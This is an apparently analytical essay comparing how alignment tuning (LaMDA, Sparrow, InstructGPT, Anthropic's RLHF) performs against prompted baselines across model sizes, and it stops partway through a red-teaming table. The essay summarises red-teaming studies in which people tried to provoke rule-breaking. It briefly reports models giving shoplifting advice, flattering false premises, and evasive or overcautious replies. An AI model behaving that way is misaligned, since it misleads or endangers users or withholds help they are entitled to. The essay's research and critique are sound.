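| Interesting | 10.8 | 11.3 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| Safe | 84.8 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Grounded | 45.0 | 47.1 | 57.9 | 8.0 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Informative | 29.2 | 29.5 | 41.3 | 12.6 | 20.7 | 21.0 |

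Increasing model size alone added 12 to 13 points on the two factual measures between the smallest model and the largest, and 5 points or less on the other four. These figures may overstate the effect of size, because the 137-billion-parameter model also trained on about six times as many tokens as the other two.

Tuning clearly improved the sensibleness of replies more in larger models. The gain rose from 5.2 to 12.1 points, an increase of more than three standard errors with about 1,480 test conversations. The gain in informativeness also grew with size, by a little over two standard errors. The gain in groundedness probably did too, since its fall from 17.5 to 15.3 points between the two larger models is well within the noise.

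On the other three measures, the gain from tuning shows no reliable trend with model size. The gain in specific replies was large and nearly constant. The gains in interesting and safe replies were somewhat smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, but by less than two standard errors. The smaller gain in safety could also come from the ceiling at 100%, since tuning removed 59% of unsafe replies at 2 billion parameters and 60% at 137 billion. Tuning removed 22% of the smallest model's replies that did not make sense and 61% of the largest model's, so the gain on that measure grew with model size both in percentage points and as a share of failing replies removed.

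Each model ranked its own candidate replies, which may explain the difference. Larger models are probably better at evaluating whether a reply makes sense, as OpenAI's larger reward models were better at evaluating summaries. Recognising an unsafe reply may be easier, so a small model could do it nearly as well. Search could also have helped larger models more, since a model has to read the results and rewrite its answer.

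In the largest model, the stages before tool use raised groundedness by 10.0 points, and learning to use the tools added another 5.3. Sensibleness fell by half a point at the tool-use stage. The researchers did not tabulate this breakdown for the smaller models, so it is unclear how much of the growth on the factual measures was due to search.

In an early example of a small tuned model beating a large untuned one, the tuned 2-billion-parameter model scored higher than the untuned 137-billion-parameter model on every measure except groundedness, though only by half a point on informativeness. Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that an untuned model might need to be several orders of magnitude larger than 137 billion parameters to match their best model on sensibleness. At the average rate of improvement between the smallest and largest untuned models, it would need to be more than a million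 times larger, mostly because untuned models improved so little with size on this measure.

Like Solaiman and Dennison's experiment, these comparisons had no prompted baseline. A prompt containing a few specific answers might have produced part of the 29-point gain in specificity.

Thoppilan and colleagues did compare tuned and untuned models with the same short prompt in two role-playing tests. In one, a single greeting introduced the model as Mount Everest. In the other, a few turns of dialogue set it up to recommend music. Crowdworkers marked replies as helpful if they were useful and the information in them checked out:

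| Role | Helpful, untuned | Helpful, tuned | In character, untuned | In character, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18% | 65% | 85% | 91% |
| Music | 31% | 57% | 84% | 89% |

A very short prompt was enough to set a model's character, and tuning added little to that, but the tuned models were more helpful. When one user asked an untuned model playing a mountain how high it was, it replied that they were "probably not worthy of such information yet". Some of the difference in helpfulness must come from search, which only the tuned models had, since crowdworkers counted unsupported facts and broken links against a reply. The researchers collected only about 600 replies across the four models and did not report these results by model size.

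The safety scores also bear on the toxicity results at Anthropic and DeepMind. LaMDA's safety test used provocative messages from users, and the larger untuned models did slightly better on it, without any prompt telling them to be polite. The comparison is rough because the measures differ and the largest LaMDA model had more training. But it suggests that putting a base model in a conversation, rather than giving it a sentence to finish, may itself prevent some of the increase in toxicity with size. The prompts used at Anthropic and DeepMind would then explain less of their results.

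### Adding human judgements to a prompted model

The Sparrow study included a prompted baseline, which LaMDA lacked, but tested only one model size. Glaese and colleagues compared three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla: one with only a prompt, one with SFT and one with RLHF. The tuned versions kept a prompt, as Dialogue-Tuned Gopher had. The experiment therefore measures the gain from adding human judgements to a prompt, but not how that gain changes with model size.

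The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats, not claiming to have feelings and not giving financial advice. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In another, they tried to get the model to break one assigned rule and then reported whether it had. The researchers used this data to train one reward model for preference and another to estimate the probability that a reply breaks a given rule. They used the preferred replies and good conversations in which the model broke no rule for SFT, then used RLHF to raise the model's scores from both reward models.

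Reranking also uses the reward models, but without changing the model that writes the replies. The model writes eight replies, four of them with search results, and the system shows the one with the highest combined score from the reward models. Raters preferred reranked replies whether the underlying model was prompted, supervised or trained with RLHF.

Raters preferred RLHF with reranking over the other versions, and it was also the most resistant to attacks. When people tried to make it break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Both SFT and RLHF lowered this rate compared with the prompted model, so including examples of declining in the prompt was less effective than training.

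The gain over the prompt was less impressive for factual support. Raters judged whether replies with search evidence were plausible and supported by that evidence:

| Model | No reranking | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 70% | 71% |
| SFT | 57% | 76% |
| RLHF | Not reported | 78% |

Without reranking, the supervised model did worse than the prompted one, but it also gave evidence more often (84% of the time against 70%), so it may have attempted harder cases. With reranking, the RLHF model beat the prompted one by 7 points, a little under two standard errors. A prompted model with search and a good reward model was therefore a strong competitor on this measure.

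The researchers also rated the factual accuracy of 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a prompted model that could not search. They marked 63% of Sparrow's rated answers as fully true, compared with 44% of the prompted model's. That comparison combines the effects of training, reranking and search.

The choice of reward mattered as much as whether the model was trained at all. When the researchers trained only for preference, raters liked the replies much more, but the model broke more rules. Adding the rule scores and adversarial conversations reduced violations. Even then, Sparrow was no better than the baselines at avoiding stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being. They also noted that search often found convincing support for medical answers, which may have counteracted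 the prompt's example of declining to give one.

RLHF also increased bias on ambiguous questions about social groups, where the right answer is "I don't know". The average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seemed to come from the model abstaining less often.

Sparrow and LaMDA both improved at a fixed model size when tuned with human judgements, though only Sparrow used reinforcement learning. Tuning Gopher without such judgements gave no measurable gain, which suggests that the judgements mattered. But LaMDA and Sparrow also had search and a learned way of choosing among candidate replies, and Dialogue-Tuned Gopher had neither. To isolate the value of the judgements, DeepMind would have had to tune one model on unfiltered conversation and another on conversation that people had rated, then compare them with the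 same prompt and no search.

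## InstructGPT: a 1.3-billion-parameter tuned model against GPT-3, March 2022

Unlike the LaMDA and Sparrow studies, OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment had both a prompted baseline and several model sizes. Ouyang and colleagues compared plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prompt, SFT models and RLHF models at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3. The evidence for this is good when GPT-3 has no prompt but weaker when it has one. In the paper's automatic test scores, the effect of tuning grows with model size on some tests but not on others.

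OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its paid service in January 2022, two months before the paper came out. The versions it released were trained on the same human data as the paper's models, but by a slightly different method.

### Training data and objective

Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out an earlier InstructGPT model, trained with SFT only, on OpenAI's Playground website. To train that first model, contractors had to write prompts themselves, because GPT-3's customers rarely submitted plain instructions. The final training sets were:

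| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The 12,725 SFT prompts are less varied than the same number of separately written prompts would be, because the researchers made several prompts from a single instruction by swapping its examples. The answers were also short, and half of those written for contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

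To recover the academic test scores that ordinary RLHF had lowered, the researchers added a third term to what the training maximises:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + γ log π(z)

The first two terms are the reward and the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. In the third, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and π(z) is the probability the model in training gives it. The model therefore has to keep predicting ordinary text well while it learns to earn a high reward. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pieces of pretraining text for every output the model wrote. They called this version PPO-ptx, after the reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) and the pretraining mix. "InstructGPT" in the paper normally means PPO-ptx.

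Strengthening the penalty instead did not fully restore the lost test scores, even when the researchers raised β to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. It also sharply reduced the reward. The recovery was probably incomplete because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts. If few customers ask for French news in English, the penalty does little to protect translation.

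One reward model, with 6 billion parameters, scored the outputs at all three model sizes. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation work, each model had a reward model of its own size, so the larger summariser also had a better reward model. Ouyang and colleagues removed that difference, which makes it easier to see the effect of the trained model's own size. But their reward model was almost five times as large as the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 29 times smaller than the 175-billion-parameter one. If a small reward model can't recognise the best answers a large model can write, the results will understate the large model's gain.

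Preliminary experiments suggest that larger reward models could predict preferences better, but that the 6-billion-parameter ones "led to equally strong PPO models". Training the smaller ones also took less compute and was more stable.

### The prompted baseline

Two of the paper's authors, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a competition to find a prefix for GPT-3, a text with a few examples that goes before a customer's instruction. Each spent an hour experimenting and submitted two prefixes. The reward model then scored GPT-3's outputs with each prefix on a set of validation prompts, and one of Almeida's prefixes won.

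The InstructGPT prefix was chosen more systematically than Anthropic's HHH prompt, which Olsson and Kaplan did not select by any score, but it was chosen from only four candidates. The footnote describing the competition does not specify which size of GPT-3 was used in the search. If it was the largest, the prefix may have suited the smaller models less well, which would exaggerate how much the prompted baseline improves with size.

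Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size in 85% (±3) of direct comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the prefix in 71% (±4). On the Elo scale used in chess, these are leads of about 300 and 155 points. The prefix, which took an hour to find, therefore closed roughly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

The researchers also tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections of academic tasks, using about a million examples from each. In Google's experiment, FLAN's tuning had hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but it had a good chance of helping a model as large as GPT-3. The two tuned models performed about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%.

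OpenAI's SFT model, trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts, beat the FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3, which won only 29.8% and 26.8% of their comparisons with it. The paper calls them "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which understates the gap.

More training on the same data would probably not have helped, because the reward model's score for the FLAN version levelled off after about 400,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues blamed the kind of data. Classification and question answering, which dominate academic collections because they are easy to score, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. They also thought it was hard to make academic datasets as varied as what real users type.

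### The 1.3-billion-parameter result

The published evidence for the small model is a chart of each model's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had a higher win rate than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The claim that it also beats the *prompted* GPT-3 is supported only by the same chart and a sentence in the introduction saying that the result "holds true even when we add a few-shot prompt". The chart has 95% error bars, but the text doesn't give either win rate or the difference between them.

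Other results in the paper can be used to test this kind of indirect comparison. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 version of GPT-3 won 26.8% of its own. From these rates, the Elo formula predicts that InstructGPT would win about 88% of direct comparisons with the T0 version, but it won 79%. For the FLAN version, the formula predicts 87%, but InstructGPT won 78%.

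So the indirect method picked the right winner both times but overstated its lead by more than the error margins can explain. A single rating per model can't capture how models do well on different prompts. This only matters when two models are close, since a direct comparison could then reverse their order. Unfortunately, the paper reports no direct comparison between the small InstructGPT and the prompted GPT-3, though it would have been cheap to have raters make one.

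The result against plain GPT-3 is well supported, and the result against prompted GPT-3 is likely but not certain. Neither result shows whether the gain from tuning grows with model size.

The chart gives win rates for tuned and untuned models at every size, which is the right kind of data for seeing whether the gaps between the curves widen or narrow, but the researchers did not discuss this. Win rates also make the gaps hard to compare, because a small untuned model loses nearly every comparison with a strong 175-billion-parameter opponent.

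### Objections to the comparison

The test prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT model, so they were mostly plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The paper illustrates this kind of prompt with a made-up example, a numbered list of baby names that starts with Alfred and Theo and leaves the third for the model to fill in. The results did not change significantly, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

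The researchers left GPT-3 with the prefix out of this second test because customers had already designed these prompts for GPT-3. In effect, the customers had provided a prompted baseline tailored to each task, and InstructGPT still beat it. That is reassuring, but some customers were presumably poor prompt writers, so the test doesn't show that InstructGPT would beat GPT-3 with the best prompts people could find.

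Another objection is that the raters also supplied the training data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and a model trained on their rankings might just have learned their tastes. To test this, the researchers hired other raters from the same two vendors, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original contractors did.

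The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Individual tastes therefore explain little of the result, though it may still depend on tastes that all the contractors shared. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, and they worked from OpenAI's written instructions.

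Under their instructions, the contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This change made the test a little harder for InstructGPT, which won by criteria somewhat different from the ones it had trained on.

A preference is also not a measure of ability. When the models had some solved examples in their input, the small InstructGPT did far worse than the large GPT-3 on academic tests:

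| Test | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing the right ending | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP, reading with counting and arithmetic | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 27.7 | 39.9 |

On HellaSwag, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 55.0, so tuning had left the small model's ability almost unchanged. Raters preferred the less capable model because it did what they asked. That preference is sensible for many customers, but the small model matched a far larger one only in following instructions.

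Even the largest InstructGPT model could give answers that pleased the user but were wrong. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it reported theories that this helps the brain out of its altered state. It could also help with harmful requests. When asked about shoplifting, GPT-3 responded with more questions of the same sort, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The researchers chose both prompts to illustrate weaknesses, and they considered the tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

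### Truthfulness by model size

On TruthfulQA, specially trained models judged whether answers were true and whether they were informative. The researchers tried three prompts. One contained six example questions with answers. Another was an instruction to answer carefully, and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The third combined the two. Since the base models received the same text, these are comparisons with a prompted model of a kind. The table shows how many percentage points tuning added to the share of answers that were both true and informative:

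| Prompt | PPO-ptx, 1.3B | PPO-ptx, 6B | PPO-ptx, 175B | No pretraining mix, 1.3B | No pretraining mix, 6B | No pretraining mix, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 9.2 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 33.1 | 38.8 | 50.1 |
| Instruction | 12.7 | 13.8 | 26.8 | 34.7 | −2.5 | 15.6 |
| Both | 2.4 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 57.1 | 43.7 | 34.6 |

The gain grows with model size in only some of the comparisons. In the first row, for PPO-ptx, it rises from 9 to 44 points, far more than chance could explain with 817 questions. The instruction alone also gives a rising gain, though a smaller one. With both prompts, however, the gain peaks at 6 billion parameters, and without the pretraining mix it falls steadily from 57 points to 35.

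The pretraining mix explains part of the steep rise in the first row. It reduced the smallest model's gain by 24 points and the largest model's by only 6. The researchers used the same γ at every size, and they warned that pretraining text could make some bad behaviour more likely again. A small model learning from web text may be more likely to also relearn its misconceptions. A lower γ for the smallest model might have made the trend much flatter.

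The instruction to abstain when unsure makes the other two rows harder to interpret. With the instruction alone, the 6-billion-parameter model without the pretraining mix gave true answers 92.8% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 18.7% of the time, because it mostly declined to answer. GPT-3 followed the instruction less well and often gave a confident falsehood. The combined score counts "I have no comment" as a failure, so a model that follows the instruction better can get a lower score.

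The automatic judges behind these numbers overstated the gains of OpenAI's reinforcement learning models. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, pointed this out, and the researchers thank them in the acknowledgements. When people rated the answers instead, most of the models showed what the researchers call small but significant improvements. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

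In the original introduction, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

The human ratings still give some evidence that the gain grows with model size, since PPO-ptx was slightly harmful at 1.3 billion parameters but helped at the larger sizes. They also support the suspicion about the pretraining mix, because the small model trained without it did improve. I would not rely much on the 44-point figure.

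### Toxicity by model size

The researchers gave each model 5,000 sentence openings of widely varying toxicity and scored the continuations automatically from 0 to 1. They did this with no instruction, and again with a request to complete the sentence in a polite, respectful and unbiased manner. The average scores were:

| | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no request | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.231 |
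| GPT-3, respectful request | 0.211 | 0.232 | 0.233 |
| InstructGPT, no request | 0.228 | 0.227 | 0.234 |
| InstructGPT, respectful request | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.196 |

When the models were asked to be polite, tuning lowered toxicity by 0.032, 0.028 and 0.037 at the three model sizes, a similar gain at each. Without that request, tuning made practically no difference.

Anthropic's toxicity test did not include a base model that got the request without the HHH prompt. GPT-3's scores also provide a rough version of that control, and the request did not lower toxicity at 6 or 175 billion parameters. The wording and the models differ between the two tests, but this suggests that a request alone was not enough, and that the conversations in the HHH prompt helped the large models act on it.

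InstructGPT's greater obedience also made it more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for the most biased and offensive completion possible. Its toxicity score was higher by 0.013 at the smallest model size, 0.251 at the middle size and 0.115 at the largest.

### The alignment tax by model size

The same table of results shows how much tuning cost on academic tests. The figures below are the tuned model's score minus GPT-3's at the same size, in points out of 100. "With examples" means that the input contained solved examples of the task:

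| Test | PPO-ptx, 1.3B | PPO-ptx, 6B | PPO-ptx, 175B | No pretraining mix, 1.3B | No pretraining mix, 6B | No pretraining mix, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 |
| DROP, with examples | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| SQuADv2 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
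| Translation | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 |
| Translation, with examples | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 |
| HellaSwag | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

Among the models trained without the pretraining mix, the largest lost the most performance relative to GPT-3 of the same size in seven of the eight rows. This is the opposite of what Anthropic reported for its own RLHF models a month later, and of what one would expect if larger models forgot less. It may be partly because the larger GPT-3 models started from higher scores. On DROP without examples, GPT-3's score rose from 17.7 to 27.5 with size, while all three models trained without the mix scored between 12 and 15.

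The pretraining mix removed most of the tax, and on HellaSwag it turned a loss into a gain that grew with model size. On DROP without solved examples in the prompt, however, the tax remained and still grew with size. Much of that tax probably comes from the form of the answers. DROP scores an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", a model that writes a full sentence containing "25 to 44" loses marks for the extra words. Solved examples show the model what form to use, and with them the tax shrank to less than 2 points at every size.

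The SFT results support this reading. Without examples, the SFT models also scored below GPT-3 on DROP, by 4.4, 6.7 and 11.7 points, but with examples the two larger models scored slightly above it. The growing tax was therefore present before any reinforcement learning, and a few examples removed it in those two models.

DROP and SQuADv2 also favor the pretraining mix, because the researchers used them to choose γ. Translation is a fairer test, and the tuned models still scored below GPT-3 on it, both with and without examples in the prompt. That gap showed no clear trend with model size. In longer runs with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, so the measured loss might depend on when training stops.

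### Tuning against a hundredfold increase in size

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the same model size, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining figure.

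The advice to tune models rather than enlarge them seems right for a company in OpenAI's position in 2022. Plain GPT-3 got better at following instructions so slowly as it grew that raters preferred the smallest of the three models, once tuned, to an untuned model with 135 times as many parameters. But adding a prefix to the prompt, which needs no training, closed about half the gap between plain and tuned GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters. A developer deciding whether to pay for tuning should count only the other half as its benefit.

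The compute figures also exclude the work of contractors, who wrote thousands of answers and ranked outputs for more than 33,000 prompts. The researchers state in the conference version's checklist that they did not report what this work cost. For the small model, tuning took more than 1.6% of total compute, because the reward model and a second 6-billion-parameter network used in the reinforcement learning were both larger than the model being tuned.

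In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted this and other improvements into a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute a model without the improvement would need to match one with it. For InstructGPT, they estimated a gain of more than 3,900-fold on following instructions and more than 130-fold on some language benchmarks, but no gain on many others.

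The spread of the estimates matters more than the largest one, because InstructGPT's training was worth an enormous increase in compute on the behaviour it targeted and nothing on many other tests. This fits the HellaSwag and translation scores. The figure of 3,900 also goes beyond any direct comparison in OpenAI's experiment, where the largest model had only 135 times as many parameters as the smallest and, like all GPT-3 models, trained on the same number of tokens. Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in their individual estimates. They estimated that the tuning used compute equal to 0.31% of training compute, about a fifth of what OpenAI's figures imply.

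They also calculated each gain only at the scale used in the paper that introduced the method. They noted that some improvements, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, usually help larger models more, and left open how such gains change with training compute.

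## Human-feedback training against the prompted baseline at Anthropic, 2022

OpenAI reported direct comparisons with its prompted baseline only at 175 billion parameters, whereas Anthropic already had models of seven sizes with the HHH prompt trained in. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) appeared a month after the InstructGPT paper. Its RLHF training started from these distilled models, and the largest of them served as the reference for human ratings. People preferred the RLHF models by a margin that was roughly constant across model sizes. Later that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), paid participants tried to provoke the models into bad behaviour. The HHH prompt gave almost no protection at any of the three sizes tested.

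### Two kinds of comparison

Crowdworkers talked to a model and saw two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task involving text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The preference model learned from these harmlessness comparisons to score the less harmful reply higher.

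| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 52-billion-parameter model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, showing the best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, retrained about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose workers for their writing ability, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues did not expect the workers to check facts, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

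The researchers recognised a flaw in the harmlessness data. Each conversation continued from the worse reply, so the data contained many examples of behaviour to avoid but few good answers to hostile users. Some early RLHF models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers reduced this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), a later audit of the dataset, also found quality problems and a poor conception of harmlessness. It reports that training on the data can produce exaggerated caution, to different degrees for different demographic groups. Evasion therefore accounts for part of the score when these models do well on harmlessness.

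### The gain over the distilled models

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and fitted Elo scores to their choices. They published the scores by model size as a chart, without a table of Elo gaps or win rates. They describe the lines for the RLHF and distilled models as "roughly parallel", which means that an RLHF model beats the distilled model of its own size about equally often at every size. This suggests that the gain over a prompted baseline changes little with size. The evidence on this point is better than OpenAI's or DeepMind's because the largest models in the chart are more than fifty times the size of the smallest.

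The researchers also concluded that RLHF improved the models by "a huge margin" compared with simply making them larger. Both findings can be true, because the increase in size that would match RLHF depends on how steeply the baseline's ratings rise with size. In Anthropic's 2021 ratings, a fourfold increase in size was worth about 115 Elo points among the smaller models but only 35 between the two largest. A hypothetical 150-point gain from RLHF would equal a sixfold increase in size at the steeper rate and about a 380-fold increase at the shallower one.

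In 2022, the distilled models' scores rose even more slowly with model size than the prompted models' scores had in 2021, possibly in part because of a change in sampling. The prompted models had used top-p sampling, which restricts each choice to the most probable tokens. Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF models gave better replies without it, so they turned it off for every model in the comparison. The researchers thought that changes in the crowdworkers or their expectations might also have contributed.

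The comparison therefore ran the distilled models without top-p sampling, a setting chosen to suit the RLHF models. If this hurt the large distilled models most, it would explain the compressed scores and mean that RLHF's gain over a well-configured baseline shrinks with model size. Running each model at its best setting would have tested this.

Another complication is that the preference models used in training may also have varied in size. Ganguli and colleagues, who used models from the same project, describe each RLHF model as trained against a preference model of its own size. If this was also true of the models in the Elo chart, the small ones trained against weaker preference models and still gained about as much as the large ones. With equally good preference models, they might have gained more.

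Bai and colleagues explained the parallel lines with a pattern in the training runs. For much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

reward gain ≈ c √D_KL(π || π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before RLHF, π is the model during it, and c is a constant. If training moves the model a small distance δ, the reward normally changes in proportion to δ. The KL divergence starts at zero, its lowest possible value, and near a minimum it grows in proportion to δ². The reward gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

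When models of all sizes were trained against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model, c was about the same for each. A similar c explains equal gains only if every model also moves equally far from its starting point, and the smaller models were harder to train stably.

The preference model's scores, converted at 174 Elo points per unit of reward, also predicted much larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed. A significant part of this error arose because the crowdworkers talked with the models being rated, whereas most of the preference model's test conversations came from other models.

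Preference comparisons also do not always give a consistent ranking. When judging helpfulness, crowdworkers rated a version trained only for helpfulness above the helpful-and-harmless version. Yet they preferred the helpful-and-harmless version to professional writers' replies 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only version 51% of the time. The researchers suspected this was because the writers' questions differed from the crowdworkers' own.

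The preference model could also improve the distilled assistant without RLHF. The researchers had the distilled 52-billion-parameter model write 64 replies and showed only the one the preference model scored highest. They roughly estimated that their best RLHF models did about as well as this or better. The distilled model could therefore already produce good replies, and much of what RLHF did was make them common. DeepMind's reranking results for Sparrow also support this conclusion.

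### An alignment bonus for large models

Bai and colleagues compared base and RLHF models on seven academic tests covering exam questions, school science, trivia, common sense and story completion. Without solved examples in the input, RLHF lowered the average score of small models but raised it at 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, with the effect turning positive at around 10 billion. When the input contained solved examples, the two large RLHF models did about as well as their base models.

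These tests do not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the prompt. The RLHF models started from context-distilled models, so their improvement over the base models includes any improvement from distillation.

A coding test did include the prompt. The researchers applied RLHF to models with extra Python training and tested them on HumanEval, where RLHF again hurt small models and helped large ones. Giving the HHH prompt to the large Python model without RLHF improved its score more than RLHF did. As in the 2021 coding test, the code examples in the prompt and its claim to have tested the function may explain this.

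On TruthfulQA, as on coding, the gain from RLHF grew with model size, but a prompt written for the task did better. RLHF improved the large models' TruthfulQA scores, but putting 50 of the test's own examples in a base model's input produced more than twice the improvement.

### Why OpenAI found the opposite

In OpenAI's experiment, when RLHF included no pretraining text, the largest model's scores on academic tests usually fell the furthest below those of its base model. The two laboratories' experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to a single cause, but some explanations fit the data better than others.

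OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests. OpenAI's largest losses were in reading comprehension and translation, where the model writes an answer and the score depends on its wording. Five of Anthropic's seven tests were multiple choice. TriviaQA, which requires a written answer, was the only one of the seven on which RLHF did not help the large models. This explanation fits a later finding by Lin and colleagues, cited in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

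Different tests can't fully explain the different results, because both laboratories used HellaSwag. Without examples in the input, OpenAI's RLHF models lost a few points on it at every size, while Anthropic's two large models gained. OpenAI got results similar to Anthropic's only when it mixed pretraining text into RLHF.

Anthropic did not mix in pretraining text during RLHF, but it started from different models than OpenAI did. OpenAI first used SFT, which by itself lowered scores on the DROP reading test, and lowered them more in larger models. Anthropic skipped SFT and used context distillation, with half of the text drawn from the pretraining data, so its models may have started RLHF with more of their original abilities intact. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably did not protect those abilities, since Anthropic set it at only 0.001, compared with OpenAI's 0.02.

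The question format probably contributed too. Anthropic listed the possible answers in its multiple-choice questions, which the researchers say tends to help large models and hurt small ones. A large model that has learned to follow instructions may make better use of the list, while a base model can learn the format from solved examples. This would explain why the bonus disappeared once the input contained examples. OpenAI's losses on DROP also shrank with examples, so part of both the tax and the bonus seems to reflect whether a model understands what kind of answer the test requires.

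Bai and colleagues raised the possibility that the alignment tax on Anthropic's small models may have come from the feedback used to train them rather than their size. Nearly all the comparisons used to train the preference models were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write quite different replies, so their preference models had to score text unlike their training data. OpenAI's smallest model, by contrast, was trained with a reward model larger than itself.

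Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment training has "essentially no cost" to the performance of large models. That was too broad even on the evidence of 2022, because alignment training still made OpenAI's largest model worse at translation after the researchers had mixed in pretraining text. *Safety Tax* (2025) later examined reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. It found that safety training made these models safe again after reasoning training had weakened their safeguards, but also reduced their reasoning ability.

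### People trying to defeat the prompt

Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures. Each worker chose a topic, talked to an assistant for about four turns and tried to make it say something harmful. At each turn the worker saw two replies and continued with the more harmful one. The workers did not know which model they were talking to. They made 38,961 attacks, though about 50 people made 80% of them.

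The researchers tested four kinds of assistant at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The plain model had one example conversation in its input to make it act as an assistant, while the prompted model had all 14 conversations in the HHH prompt. In rejection sampling, the prompted model generated 16 replies, and the worker saw the two that a preference model scored as least harmful. The researchers trained the RLHF model using the same kind of preference model.

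They measured success in two ways. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). A preference model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers kept the lowest score in the conversation. The results by size were:

| Assistant | Workers' ratings | Lowest harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No clear trend | Flat |
| Prompted | No clear trend, about the same as plain | Flat, close to plain |
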